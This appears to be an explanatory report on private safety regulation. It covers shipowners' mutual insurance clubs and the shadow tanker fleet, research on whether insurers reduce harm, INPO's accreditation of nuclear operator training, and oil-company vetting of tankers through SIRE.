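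In a village insurance scheme, members know each other and can shame a neighbour who takes risks. Shipowners' clubs are also mutuals, but their members are scattered around the world. In *Mutuality at a Distance*, the geographer Paul Bennett (2000) found that the clubs depend on central managers to set entry standards, calculate premiums and prevent losses. The managers also have to work at building trust among the members. The nuclear industry had an easier task, since INPO's president could gather the heads of all 26 utilities in one room.

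In a later paper, *Mutual risk* (2001), Bennett concluded that the clubs make "a modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation. That judgement is 25 years old, but it fits the incentives in the pool, where each club bears only part of the cost of its own mistakes.

Accident and detention figures can't easily show whether club surveys make ships safer. Ports differ in how readily they detain ships for the same faults, so a classification society or club whose ships visit strict ports will look worse than one whose ships avoid them. Ships insured inside and outside the International Group of P&I Clubs also differ from the start. If the clubs turn away the oldest and worst-kept ships, their members will have fewer accidents even if the surveys never prevent one. A fair test would compare similar ships that did and did not have to pass a club's survey.

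### Tankers that trade without recognised cover

Tankers in the shadow fleet, which carries sanctioned oil, usually have no Group cover, so the clubs cannot enforce standards on them. The fleet had about 200 ships before Western governments capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel in December 2022, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*. The cap barred Western insurers from covering cargoes sold above that price. Many tankers therefore left the clubs because of what they carried, regardless of their condition, and were no longer subject to the clubs' surveys.

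Estimates of the shadow fleet's size differ because it has no official definition. The Atlantic Council cites the shipbroker BRS, which counted 1,140 shadow oil tankers in August 2025, more than 18 percent of the world's oil tankers. Another broker, Clarksons, puts the worldwide sanctions fleet at around 1,500, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned shadow fleet oil tankers threaten environmental disaster, FT reports*. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) reports that the European Union had listed 632 ships by 23 April 2026.

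Many of these ships are old and in poor condition. Anil Sharma, head of the ship recycler GMS, told the *Financial Times* in May 2026 that at least a third of the fleet should be scrapped, and perhaps more than half. Sharma has a commercial interest in scrapping because GMS buys old ships, but the head of the shipping company CMB Tech also called the ships uninsured and badly maintained.

Some of the tankers carry forged proof of insurance. Ukrainian intelligence documents described by Bloomberg showed that the tanker Paz and at least four other ships had certificates from "Seaguard P&I", supposedly based in Pinneberg, Germany. No such company exists in Germany, and its address is a block of flats, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Теневой флот РФ возит нефть по фальшивым страховкам*. Such a certificate works only if port officials accept it without checking that the insurer can pay.

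France, India, the Baltic countries and others have responded by inspecting and detaining more shadow vessels in 2026 than in earlier years, the Atlantic Council found. In March, France seized the Deyna, another tanker with doubtful insurance papers, on suspicion of evading sanctions. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* reported that Europe's crackdown on ships flying false flags was getting results. But Estonia ruled out detaining ships by force in the Baltic because it feared a military clash with Russia, and in March the United States temporarily allowed countries to buy Russian oil already at sea.

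Many owners have responded by registering their ships in Russia. A warship's crew may board a vessel they suspect of being stateless, but a genuine Russian registration removes that justification. One tanker that has used at least nine names, most recently Phoenix, was under the Russian flag by January 2026, three months after France released it. According to *Your Papers, Please*, 68 other tankers made the same change within eight months. Russia offers these ships state-sponsored insurance, and its navy has escorted tankers through the English Channel. The reflagged ships no longer need false papers but still avoid the clubs' surveys.

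When a tanker's insurance is missing, the coastal state may have to pay for a spill. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that the Caroline Bezengi, a tanker built in 2001, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude on board. Oil reached the mainland, and estimates of the clean-up cost range from $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and no insurer had come forward by early September 2026. The highest estimate is half the Group's $1 billion limit for oil pollution. If a Group club had insured the ship, Oman would have had an insurer to claim against, though the law might have capped the owner's liability below the full cost.

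## When insurance reduces harm and when it does not

Insurers in nuclear power and shipping have several ways to make their customers more careful, but nobody has shown how many accidents these methods prevent. Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers of any kind reduce harm, because insurance also creates moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looks for cases where insurance has a "net regulatory effect", meaning that the insurer's efforts to prevent losses reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

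Cristian Trout has a commercial interest in whether insurance reduces harm, because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks. He says that the company did not fund the study and that he finished the research before he joined. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the study.

### Insurers as private regulators

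Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made an influential case for insurers as regulators in a 2012 law review article, which they condensed for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that insurers often know more than government agencies about what causes accidents and have better reasons to use that knowledge. Unlike an agency, an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the resulting accidents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers from its rivals.

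Insurers have various tools for reducing harm. American car insurers encourage drivers to install Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car much easier to recover, by discounting the premium, often by 20 percent. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, which benefits an insurer that covers many cars in the same city but not the driver who buys the device. Car insurers also jointly fund safety research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

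Insurers can also monitor customers and set conditions of cover. Some car insurers use a device that records how customers drive. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, now commonly require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds older cases. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The insurers probably contributed to the decline, but technology and the kinds of work people did also changed over those two decades.

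### Why sceptics think this is rare

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. According to Trout, they regard a deductible, for example, as the absence of insurance rather than a way to prevent losses. A driver who must pay the first $1,000 of any damage has more reason to be careful than one who pays nothing, but no more than a driver without insurance.

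They also doubt that competing insurers have much reason to do more. Suppose an insurer spends $300,000 teaching a factory to handle solvents safely, and this cuts expected claims by $200,000 a year. If the factory stays for three years at the same premium, the insurer gains $300,000. But if a rival notices the improvement and wins the factory with a lower premium after the first year, the first insurer loses $100,000 and the rival gets a safer customer without paying for the training.

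Other research that Trout cites supports the sceptics. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths and found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that companies selling liability cover for directors and executives often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Insurers may also have a legal reason to avoid doing serious safety work for customers, since courts can hold them liable if they do it badly.

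### Weighing moral hazard against prevention

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing insurance with different alternatives. Suppose a company ought to spend $1 million a year on safety but, without insurance, would spend only $600,000. Once it buys insurance, moral hazard reduces this to $450,000. If the insurer's inspections and surcharges then raise it to $750,000, insurance has increased safety spending by $150,000. If they raise it only to $500,000, they have added $50,000 compared with insurance alone, but the company still spends $100,000 less than it would without insurance.

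Trout's framework follows the same steps. It starts with what he calls distortions, which are reasons why a firm's own incentives lead it to take too little care. If a firm were already taking the right amount of care, insurance could not improve on it. The framework then subtracts moral hazard and adds the insurer's efforts to prevent losses.

One distortion arises when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. For example, a chemical warehouse company might have $5 million in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of a fire that would do $50 million of damage to its neighbours. A sprinkler system costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $250,000 of expected damage a year. But the company can lose only its $5 million, so the sprinklers would reduce its own expected loss by just $25,000 a year, and it does not install them.

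Now suppose the law requires the company to insure the full $50 million. If the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $500,000 without sprinklers and $250,000 with them, so the company gains $150,000 a year by installing them. Sprinklers become worthwhile because the insurance makes the company pay for harm it would otherwise have left to its neighbours. In the silo industry, a fair discount couldn't make dust control worthwhile because the insurer covered only a loss the company would otherwise have borne.

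The result depends on the insurer knowing about the sprinklers. If it charges every warehouse $500,000 regardless of precautions, sprinklers don't lower the company's premium. Even a $20,000-a-year system that an uninsured company would have bought is no longer worth buying. The same insurance requirement can therefore increase or reduce safety. The law also has to require the cover, since the company has little reason to insure against damage it could never pay for.

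Competition can also discourage safety spending, especially on research that rivals can copy. An insurer that covers several competitors does not care which of them wins, and can spread the cost of the research across all of them. But fair premiums alone would not stop a race to release a new product, because each company would still weigh the cost of a precaution against the value of getting ahead. Trout expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety here, rather than the ideal one.

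Managers may also be overconfident and tend to treat very small risks as zero. Insurers have more reason to take such risks seriously. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, which means preparing for a one-in-200-year loss. According to Trout, American nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. With 100 reactors running, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200. Trout says the insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

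A firm may also take less care if it expects the government to rescue it or compensate its victims. Insurance premiums make the firm pay for some of the risk in advance. Government schemes often don't, because they charge careful and careless firms the same. For example, the federal programme that backs terrorism insurance collects roughly flat charges, and only after an attack.

### Catastrophes, specialists and mutuals

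Trout expects insurance to do the most good against large, rare accidents that hurt people who are not the firm's customers. Customers who can tell which power tools are dangerous can punish the company that makes them by buying from a competitor, but people who live near a refinery can't punish its owner this way. Catastrophes are also the accidents most likely to cause losses greater than the firm's assets, to lead to a government rescue, and to seem too unlikely for managers to worry about.

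Insurers also have more reason to pay attention to these risks. An insurer with thousands of small policies can wait for claims to come in and then adjust its prices, but an insurer that a single claim might ruin can't. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

The research he summarises on pollution insurance fits this pattern. For frequent, minor pollution, one study found that insurance made firms' environmental performance worse and another found at best a small improvement. For oil spills and leaking storage tanks, several studies found that insurance reduced harm. The studies covered different countries and kinds of insurance, so the size of the accident may not be the only reason their results differ.

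Insurers are often least willing to cover the risks for which they might do the most good. After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Some large construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without it, and the government had to intervene. Diseases that take decades to appear are also difficult for insurers. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed and it was too late for higher premiums to make the others more careful.

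Whether insurance reduces harm also depends on the type of insurer. A specialist can employ engineers who understand one industry, and even the sceptics accept that specialists can reduce losses. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, so they keep the savings when it prevents accidents. They may also know each other well enough to notice carelessness and apply peer pressure. According to Trout, most of the prominent successes in the literature involve mutuals.

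That record may somewhat overstate how much mutuals improve safety, since careful firms may be more willing than careless ones to insure each other. Shipowners' clubs are mutuals too, and Bennett thought they contributed only modestly to safety.

A single insurer for a whole industry has no rivals to poach the customers it has made safer. Research on Swiss housing insurance found that monopoly insurers invested more in preventing damage. But a monopoly can slow safety improvements where firms are liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers every firm may prefer not to pay for research that would raise the standard for all of them.

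### What monitoring did to drivers

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied one of these tools at a large American car insurer, which invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device reported their driving to the insurer. Drivers got a discount for signing up and could earn lower premiums later by avoiding high mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

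People who agree to monitoring are probably safer drivers to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman therefore used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how claims changed over time among monitored and unmonitored drivers. They found that drivers became 30 percent safer, on average, while the insurer monitored them. This change in behaviour explained 64 percent of the difference in risk between the two groups. Most of the rest apparently arose because safer drivers were more willing to sign up.

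*Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that drivers made 30 percent fewer claims during monitoring than in later periods, so the improvement seems not to have lasted. In the whole sample, 100 drivers made about five liability claims every six months, and a 30 percent fall from that average would prevent one or two.

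The study is good evidence that monitoring works, but it does not show that insurance makes the roads safer. All 22 states required drivers to have liability insurance, so the study compared insured drivers who had a monitoring device with insured drivers who did not. A monitored driver might still be less careful than an uninsured one, which is the comparison that matters to Abraham and Schwarcz.

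The study also supports the sceptics' point about competition. The insurer kept the driving data to itself, which helped it profit from the drivers it had identified as safe. Jin and Vasserman estimated that if the insurer were forced to publish the data, it would monitor fewer people and customers would be worse off. Few drivers signed up, partly because the average driver disliked monitoring about as much as losing $93.

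### Cyber insurance as a hard test

Preventing cyberattacks is harder for an insurer than preventing car crashes. Hackers change their methods to get round defences, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. A company's security also depends partly on its suppliers and other firms connected to its systems. Insurance may also attract ransom attacks if criminals expect insured companies to be more willing to pay.

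Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. The answers could be wrong or soon go out of date. In a passage that Trout quotes, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham reported in 2021 that insurers were using more data and technology to choose customers and set their premiums, but that this had a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on insurers' behaviour.

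Insurers have since improved their methods, according to Trout. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and work with large cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. They have also broadly agreed to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for signs of an attack.

These requirements probably prevent some claims. Multi-factor authentication can stop a thief who has only a stolen password, and insurers would have little reason to insist on it if they expected no benefit. But insurers' agreement that it helps is weaker evidence than a measured fall in breaches. Comparing companies that do and don't use these controls could also mislead, as it would with monitored drivers, because a company that already uses multi-factor authentication probably takes other precautions too. A better test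 would follow similar companies after an insurer required only some of them to adopt a control.

Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable overall, so insurers must be pricing it reasonably well. But an insurer can make a profit without preventing any attacks, by charging more or covering less, and most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. A premium based only on a company's size and industry may discourage it from expanding risky activities, but it gives the company no reason to improve its security, because better security wouldn't lower the premium.

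### Reducing liability without reducing harm

A liability insurer pays only for harm that someone can make its customer pay for. It can therefore save money either by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Insurers who advise employers on discrimination, for instance, have focused their advice on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating staff fairly, according to research by Talesh that Trout cites.

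*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) treats cyber insurance as a warning for AI policy. One reason is that lawyers provided by an insurer after a breach sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. A written account of the company's mistakes could become evidence of negligence in court. Without one, the company may be less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to repeat the mistakes.

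Suppose a frank report on a breach would add $1 million to the expected cost of settling customers' claims but help the company reduce the chance of a second breach from 10 percent to 4 percent. A second breach would do $30 million of harm, of which the insurer would pay $8 million. The report would save the insurer $480,000 in expected future claims and cost it $1 million now, so the insurer is better off without it. But the report would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm, and the extra $1 million would go to the victims of the first breach.

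Changing the law can make this kind of concealment less profitable. When laws require companies to disclose breaches, insurers gain less from keeping them quiet, and Trout says insurers and their customers have responded by working harder on prevention. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless, removes the need to hide evidence of carelessness. Workers' compensation has a similar effect, because an employer must pay for an injury at work even if nobody was at fault.

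Even under strict liability, an insurer can save money by disputing what caused an injury or how much the damages should be. It also has little financial reason to prevent harm that victims cannot trace to its customer or that the law does not compensate.

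## Accreditation of nuclear operator training

A regulator can also give force to an industry's own inspections by accepting a peer body's findings as evidence that a company obeys the law. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, has done this since 1985 for the training of nuclear plant staff. INPO, the industry's peer body, runs an accreditation scheme in which a board decides whether a plant's training programmes meet INPO's standard, reviews them periodically and can withdraw accreditation. The NRC relies on this accreditation instead of routinely inspecting most training itself.

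### From Three Mile Island to a federal rule

In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, which helped turn a fairly minor fault into a major accident. Training varied greatly between utilities. Most of it went to operators who needed a federal licence, and other staff got little, according to an INPO chronology filed with the NRC staff memo *INPO Accreditation Training* (Persensky, 1985). The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for accredited training institutions, and President Carter asked INPO to develop an accreditation programme. In August 1983, five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant became the first to be accredited.

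In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law in January 1983, Congress gave the NRC twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission guidance" on training. NRC staff wanted a binding rule and the industry opposed it, according to *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's history of the dispute. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, told the commissioners in February 1984 that a rule would "end the march to excellence". Industry officials argued that under a rule, utilities would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements.

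The commissioners largely gave way. In March 1985 they endorsed INPO's scheme in a policy statement and put off new training rules for two years, provided that the industry kept its promises.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had meanwhile introduced a bill to create a national academy for nuclear staff. INPO responded in September 1985 by setting up its own, the National Academy for Nuclear Training. The name covered the utilities' existing training centres, INPO's training division, an advisory council and the accrediting board, and there was no central campus. Zack Pate, INPO's new president, assured Moynihan that INPO was not trying to pre-empt him, though INPO's chronology describes the bill as a catalyst.

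Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC over the policy statement. In April 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had ordered mandatory requirements and that "nonmandatory suggestions" did not satisfy that order. The NRC issued a binding training rule, 10 CFR 50.120, in April 1993. The commissioners had rejected an earlier draft as "highly prescriptive" and told their staff that the rule should cover the same jobs as INPO's scheme.

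The rule requires plants to use a "systems approach to training" for nine kinds of worker, including maintenance staff, chemistry technicians and shift supervisors. A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 55, covers licensed operators. Accredited programmes already used this approach, so the NRC treated them as complying. The lawsuit therefore gave the training a legal basis without changing it much.

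### Five steps for one operator task

The systems approach bases training on an analysis of the job. The NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) describes operators who had not properly learned a task. They switched on a protection system, which starts safety equipment automatically, without realising that a low-water signal from the steam generators would also start the auxiliary feedwater pumps.

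The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft guide for its reviewers published in July 2026, sets out the five steps in general terms. A plant might apply them to this task as follows:

1. Analysis: trainers and experienced operators list the tasks in the job and choose the ones that need training. They break this task into separate actions and work out what an operator must know, including which signals start which pumps.
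2. Design: they write a learning objective, which is to predict what equipment will start before switching the system on, and decide how to test it.
3. Development: they write the lesson and the test, and set up a control-room simulator with low water in the steam generators.
4. Implementation: instructors teach the lesson, run the simulator exercise and retrain anyone who fails.
5. Evaluation: the plant checks whether operators now do the task correctly on shift. If pumps still start unexpectedly, the trainers return to the analysis.

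A reviewer can test the connections between the steps by following a single task through all five, a method the NRC calls a vertical slice. This can expose a programme that has the right paperwork but still fails. In the NRC's example, a plant has documented its job analysis, but someone has marked a task as needing no training when the analysis shows that it does, so trainees never learn it.

### How the Accrediting Board decides

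*INPO Engagement in Operator Training* (Johnson, 2012) describes a four-year cycle in which the plant assesses its own training, an INPO team visits, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit it.

INPO staff told the NRC in May 1985 that most of the utilities' early self-evaluations had failed to reflect the real deficiencies in training. The team visit was therefore important. At that time it lasted five days, and the team included evaluators recruited from INPO's member utilities. The team read reports of the plant's mishaps over the previous six months, sat in on classes and interviewed staff. It then drafted a report, the utility wrote a response, and both went to the Board.

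Outsiders hold most of the votes on the Board, which makes it unlike the rest of INPO. Under the Academy's 1985 charter, INPO's president selects a pool of 15 to 20 members, and five of them consider each application:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Utilities that belong to INPO | 2 |
| Industrial training outside nuclear power | 1 |
| Colleges and universities | 1 |
| Nominated by the NRC | 1 |

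Accreditation requires three votes, so the two utility members cannot award it on their own. In 2012, the Board still had a member nominated by the NRC, and NRC staff also attend as observers.

The Board usually considers a plant's operator programmes separately from its maintenance and technical programmes. To prepare for the Board, members of the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, review each other's self-evaluations and take part in mock hearings.

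The Board can renew accreditation, put a programme on probation for a set period, or withdraw accreditation. The plant draws up a plan to correct any weaknesses, and INPO monitors its progress.

INPO has changed this process since Johnson described it. According to the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023), INPO was due to replace the separate accreditation visit with a "Continuum Visit – Accreditation Readiness Review" in July 2023. The new process combines accreditation visits with INPO's plant evaluations and continuous monitoring. The NRC did not mention any change to the interval between hearings, so it is unclear whether the four-year cycle still applies.

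### What a plant loses without accreditation

The NRC regards accreditation as one way to comply with the training rule and does not strictly require it. An accredited programme counts as "Commission-approved", so the plant can put its graduates forward for operators' licences without first persuading the NRC that the programme is sound. The plant also avoids routine NRC inspections of most of its other training.

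Accreditation applies to the training programme, and each licence candidate must still pass a separate examination. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) explains that the plant may write this examination, subject to the NRC's approval, or ask the NRC to write it.

If the Board withdrew accreditation, the plant would have to explain to the NRC how its training still complied with the law. The NRC would then normally send inspectors to check. The NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), or Inspection Procedure 41500, describes this process. Inspections would continue until the plant regained accreditation, and the NRC would reconsider their scope and frequency at least once a year.

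The NRC revised this procedure in January 2026, replacing a version from 1995. Under the new version, the plant can propose how it will return to compliance, and the NRC tailors its inspections to that proposal. The NRC can also take no further action if the problems turn out to have "very low safety significance".

Probation has even less legal effect. Under the procedure, NRC staff read INPO's report and discuss it with the plant, but probation alone should not trigger an inspection. INPO accredits training to a "standard of excellence" above the legal minimum, so a programme can fall short of the Board's standard and still be lawful. This is a drawback of the high voluntary standard that Wilkinson defended. As a peer body raises its standard, failing to meet it becomes weaker evidence that a company has broken the law, so a regulator has less reason to act.

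Under the 1985 charter, a utility that loses accreditation can also lose its membership of the Academy and of INPO. Its contract with its property insurer requires the utility to report the loss of INPO membership.

### How often the Board penalises a plant

The Board has never withdrawn a programme's accreditation for poor training, according to the NRC's 2026 procedure. Probation is rare too, at least in the years for which the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2022) gives figures:

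| Year | Board sessions | Plants put on probation | NRC inspection findings linked to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 1 | 9 of 478 |
| 2019 | 16 | 0 | 9 of 440 |
| 2020 | 22 | 0 | 4 of 291 |
| 2021 | 22 | 0 | 7 of 278 |

The plant on probation in 2018 had its accreditation renewed later that year. All operating plants had accredited programmes when the NRC published its next report in May 2023, but that report does not give the number of probations.

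Plants have strong reasons to fix their training before the hearing, so one probation in 84 sessions does not prove that the Board is lenient. In 1985 INPO took a programme to the Board only when it was confident the programme would succeed, and mock hearings serve much the same purpose. If a plant rewrites a poor course a year before its hearing because it fears the Board, the threat has worked even though no penalty is recorded.

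There is also some evidence that the Board hesitates to use its powers. At a hearing in 2003, just before a plant's representatives came in, Board members asked INPO's staff what harm probation would do to the plant. An NRC observer noted the question, and the NRC raised it with INPO to make sure that such worries would not influence decisions. Observers that year were otherwise complimentary, praising the Board's probing questions and its scepticism towards glowing reports from INPO's teams.

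### Whether training improved

Utilities spent more on training in the scheme's early years. The industry had 10 control-room simulators in 1979 and 44 by 1985, at about $10 million each. A typical plant had once employed one training coordinator and a handful of instructors, but by 1985 the average plant had 24 instructors and five other training professionals. These figures come from INPO. The Three Mile Island accident would probably have led utilities to spend more on training even without accreditation.

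Evidence on human error is harder to interpret. The NRC searched plants' event reports and its own inspection and examination reports for staff mistakes. Training problems accounted for 7.65 percent of these mistakes in 1999 but under 4 percent (166 of 4,378) in 2003. However, the NRC put another 1,416 under "work practices", and almost 40 percent of those involved poor practices or inadequate skills. It could not tell how many of these came from bad training, so part of the improvement may depend on how it classified mistakes.

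From 2018 to 2022, the NRC linked 35 of its 1,912 inspection findings to training, and all 35 were of very low safety significance. This suggests that training is not a major weakness at American plants, but it doesn't show that accreditation is the reason. Every operating plant has accredited programmes, so there are no unaccredited plants for comparison. The NRC also seldom inspects training directly, apart from the regular retraining and retesting of licensed operators, so it has fewer chances to find faults.

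Examination results could be a better measure, but the NRC's annual training reports for 2003 and 2018–2022 do not give industry-wide pass rates. They mention failures mainly where inspectors objected to something. At one plant in 2003, for example, three of the nine crews that took a regular retest failed it. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how crews did elsewhere, or before accreditation began.

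### Secrecy and independence

The Board's charter requires it to keep its proceedings confidential. The NRC's report for 2018 to 2021 does not name the plant on probation, and NRC inspectors normally leave INPO's findings out of their public reports. After probation, the inspector stationed at the plant records only that the NRC has reviewed INPO's report. In 1985, however, Pate said INPO would publicly identify utilities that missed the accreditation deadlines, so that they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

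Confidentiality does less damage here than it might, because the regulator still has the information it needs to act. NRC staff observed 82 of the Board's 84 sessions between 2018 and 2021 and can read the accreditation reports. But people who live near a plant or invest in it may never find out that its training is on probation.

Critics can also object that the industry is judging itself, since INPO writes the standard, sends the team and chooses the Board. The Board's outside majority is a real safeguard, but its members depend heavily on what INPO's team tells them. NRC staff raised several doubts in 1985. Persensky noted that the Board had not yet deferred a single programme, and that INPO had no definite criteria for recommending programmes. INPO also needed some way to check that a plant was delivering the training the Board had approved. Over the next two years the NRC audited accredited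 programmes at eight utilities and gave a cautious endorsement, concluding that the industry was making progress.

The NRC's own inspections remain an important check. At one plant in 2003, inspectors found that some lesson plans for new operators were technically incorrect and that instructors did not know enough about the plant. The utility suspended the course while it corrected the material. The inspectors were reviewing how the plant identified and solved problems in general, so they might easily have missed this. A regulator that relies on a peer body still needs some direct inspections, partly to check whether the peer body is missing problems.

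### Palisades and new reactor designs

Accreditation probably has the most force before a plant starts operating. Palisades, a single-reactor plant on Lake Michigan, closed in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, later decided to restart it. Training was the first major technical job. From October 2023, a team led by the reactor company Westinghouse gave more than 178,000 hours of instruction on over 1,000 topics, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*. By mid-2025 the plant had accreditation for operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and engineering.

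World Nuclear News called accreditation a prerequisite for restarting Palisades and reported that operators needed accredited training before the plant could receive fuel. The NRC is generally less strict and lets a plant show that it complies in some other way. But a long argument with the NRC about an alternative would have been expensive for Holtec, which could not sell electricity from Palisades until it restarted. A plant that is already running can keep earning money while it argues, so refusing a first accreditation is likely to hurt a company more than withdrawing one later. The 1985 charter reduced this leverage by giving new plants two years after loading fuel to become accredited.

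Companies planning new kinds of reactor may be able to avoid INPO's scheme. According to the NRC's draft guide of July 2026, INPO has not yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors, and the NRC would have to approve one. A company could instead seek NRC approval for its training and then accept periodic inspections. If some companies choose accreditation and others choose NRC approval, researchers will at last have two groups to compare, though differences between the reactors will make the comparison difficult.

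## How oil companies vet tankers

Before hiring a tanker, an oil company vets it by checking whether the ship and its crew are likely to carry the cargo safely. The company considers the ship's history, its record with port inspectors and a recent inspection report. If it dislikes what it finds, it can hire another ship, so its leverage comes from the charter, the contract to hire the tanker. Oil companies share their inspection reports through the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), which the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF) has run since November 1993.

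### Why charterers began to check

Grbić, Čulin and Perković's *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* traces vetting to changes in the tanker business during the 1980s. Oil companies gave up many of their own tankers and relied more on independent owners, whom they increasingly hired for single voyages. Some of these owners had little experience or were willing to save money on safety. When oil spilled, the public often blamed the company that owned the oil, regardless of who owned the ship.

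In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon's own shipping subsidiary operated the tanker, so better vetting of other companies' ships would not have prevented the accident. But the accident showed oil companies how much a single spill could cost. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up alone.

Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes a ship's owner and operator pay for clean-up and damage in American waters. The Act caps their liability, but they lose the cap if they caused the spill through gross negligence or by breaking a federal safety rule. A company that hires a tanker for one voyage is not normally liable under the Act, though state laws can make it liable. The Act therefore gave the strongest incentive to oil companies that still ran their own ships, while reputation probably mattered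 more to the others.

The tanker Erika, built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying heavy fuel oil for the French company Total, which had vetted and accepted the ship. In 2012 France's highest court upheld Total's criminal conviction for pollution and also held it liable for damages, because it had been reckless in its vetting. After that ruling, oil companies that chartered tankers risked legal consequences for careless vetting as well as for using a bad ship.

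### One tanker's inspection

A made-up tanker, the Marigold, will unload in Rotterdam in three weeks, and its operator, the company that manages it, wants it inspected there. The steps below follow OCIMF's guidance for users of SIRE 2.0, the current version.

1. **Preparation.** The operator fills in questionnaires about the ship's design and recent history. It also uploads certificates and a standard set of photographs, which OCIMF recommends updating about every six months.
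2. **Request.** The operator asks an oil company, here Company A, to commission the inspection. If Company A agrees, it assigns an accredited inspector. The operator must confirm that its information is complete at least 48 hours before the visit.
3. **Inspection.** The inspector examines the hull, machinery and equipment, watches the crew at work and asks officers about duties that do not arise that day, such as using the lifeboats. Inspections under the previous version usually took about ten hours, according to Grbić and colleagues.
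4. **Closing meeting.** The inspector has found that the emergency fire pump is slow to start and that one officer cannot explain how to test a gas detector. The ship's master can offer more evidence before the inspector settles the wording.
5. **Comment.** Company A checks the report and releases it to the operator, which has 14 days to respond. The operator might attach proof that it has repaired the pump. If it writes nothing, the report goes into the database anyway.
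6. **Sale.** OCIMF's members can buy the report for £47. Other qualifying buyers, such as oil traders and terminal operators, pay £58, and government safety inspectors get it free. The report stays on sale for 12 months.

Each buyer then decides for itself. Company B may refuse the Marigold until it has proof that the pump works, Company C may accept the operator's explanation, and Company D may want a newer report.

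The cost to the owner depends on how many customers object. If the Marigold earns $40,000 a day and their refusals leave it idle for five days, the owner loses $200,000, probably far more than the pump repair would cost. The owner loses nothing if Company C hires it at once for the same price. If all the large oil companies refuse a tanker, its owner can look for less demanding customers, as shadow fleet owners have done.

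A SIRE report is hard for most tankers to avoid. *Navigating the Human Factor*, a Swedish student thesis by Montenegro and Nylund, describes it as a mark of quality that a tanker needs to carry cargo for the oil industry. Many charters also contain vetting clauses, so losing an oil company's approval can cost the owner money during a contract as well as before one.

OCIMF's *Annual Report 2026* shows how widely companies share inspection reports. In 2025 inspectors uploaded 24,450 reports on 10,039 ships, and users downloaded reports 188,034 times. Another table lists 181,523 purchases. Either figure is more than seven times the number of new reports. If each buyer had sent its own inspector, crews would have faced several times as many visits.

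### Why a report contains no pass or fail

A SIRE report lists what the inspector observed, without an overall score or verdict. OCIMF leaves buyers to decide which ships are acceptable. It does not tell them how often a ship needs inspecting, and it does not rank operators. In an account of an earlier version of SIRE, OCIMF also disclaimed any opinion on whether the reports were accurate. It now employs quality assessors who monitor inspectors.

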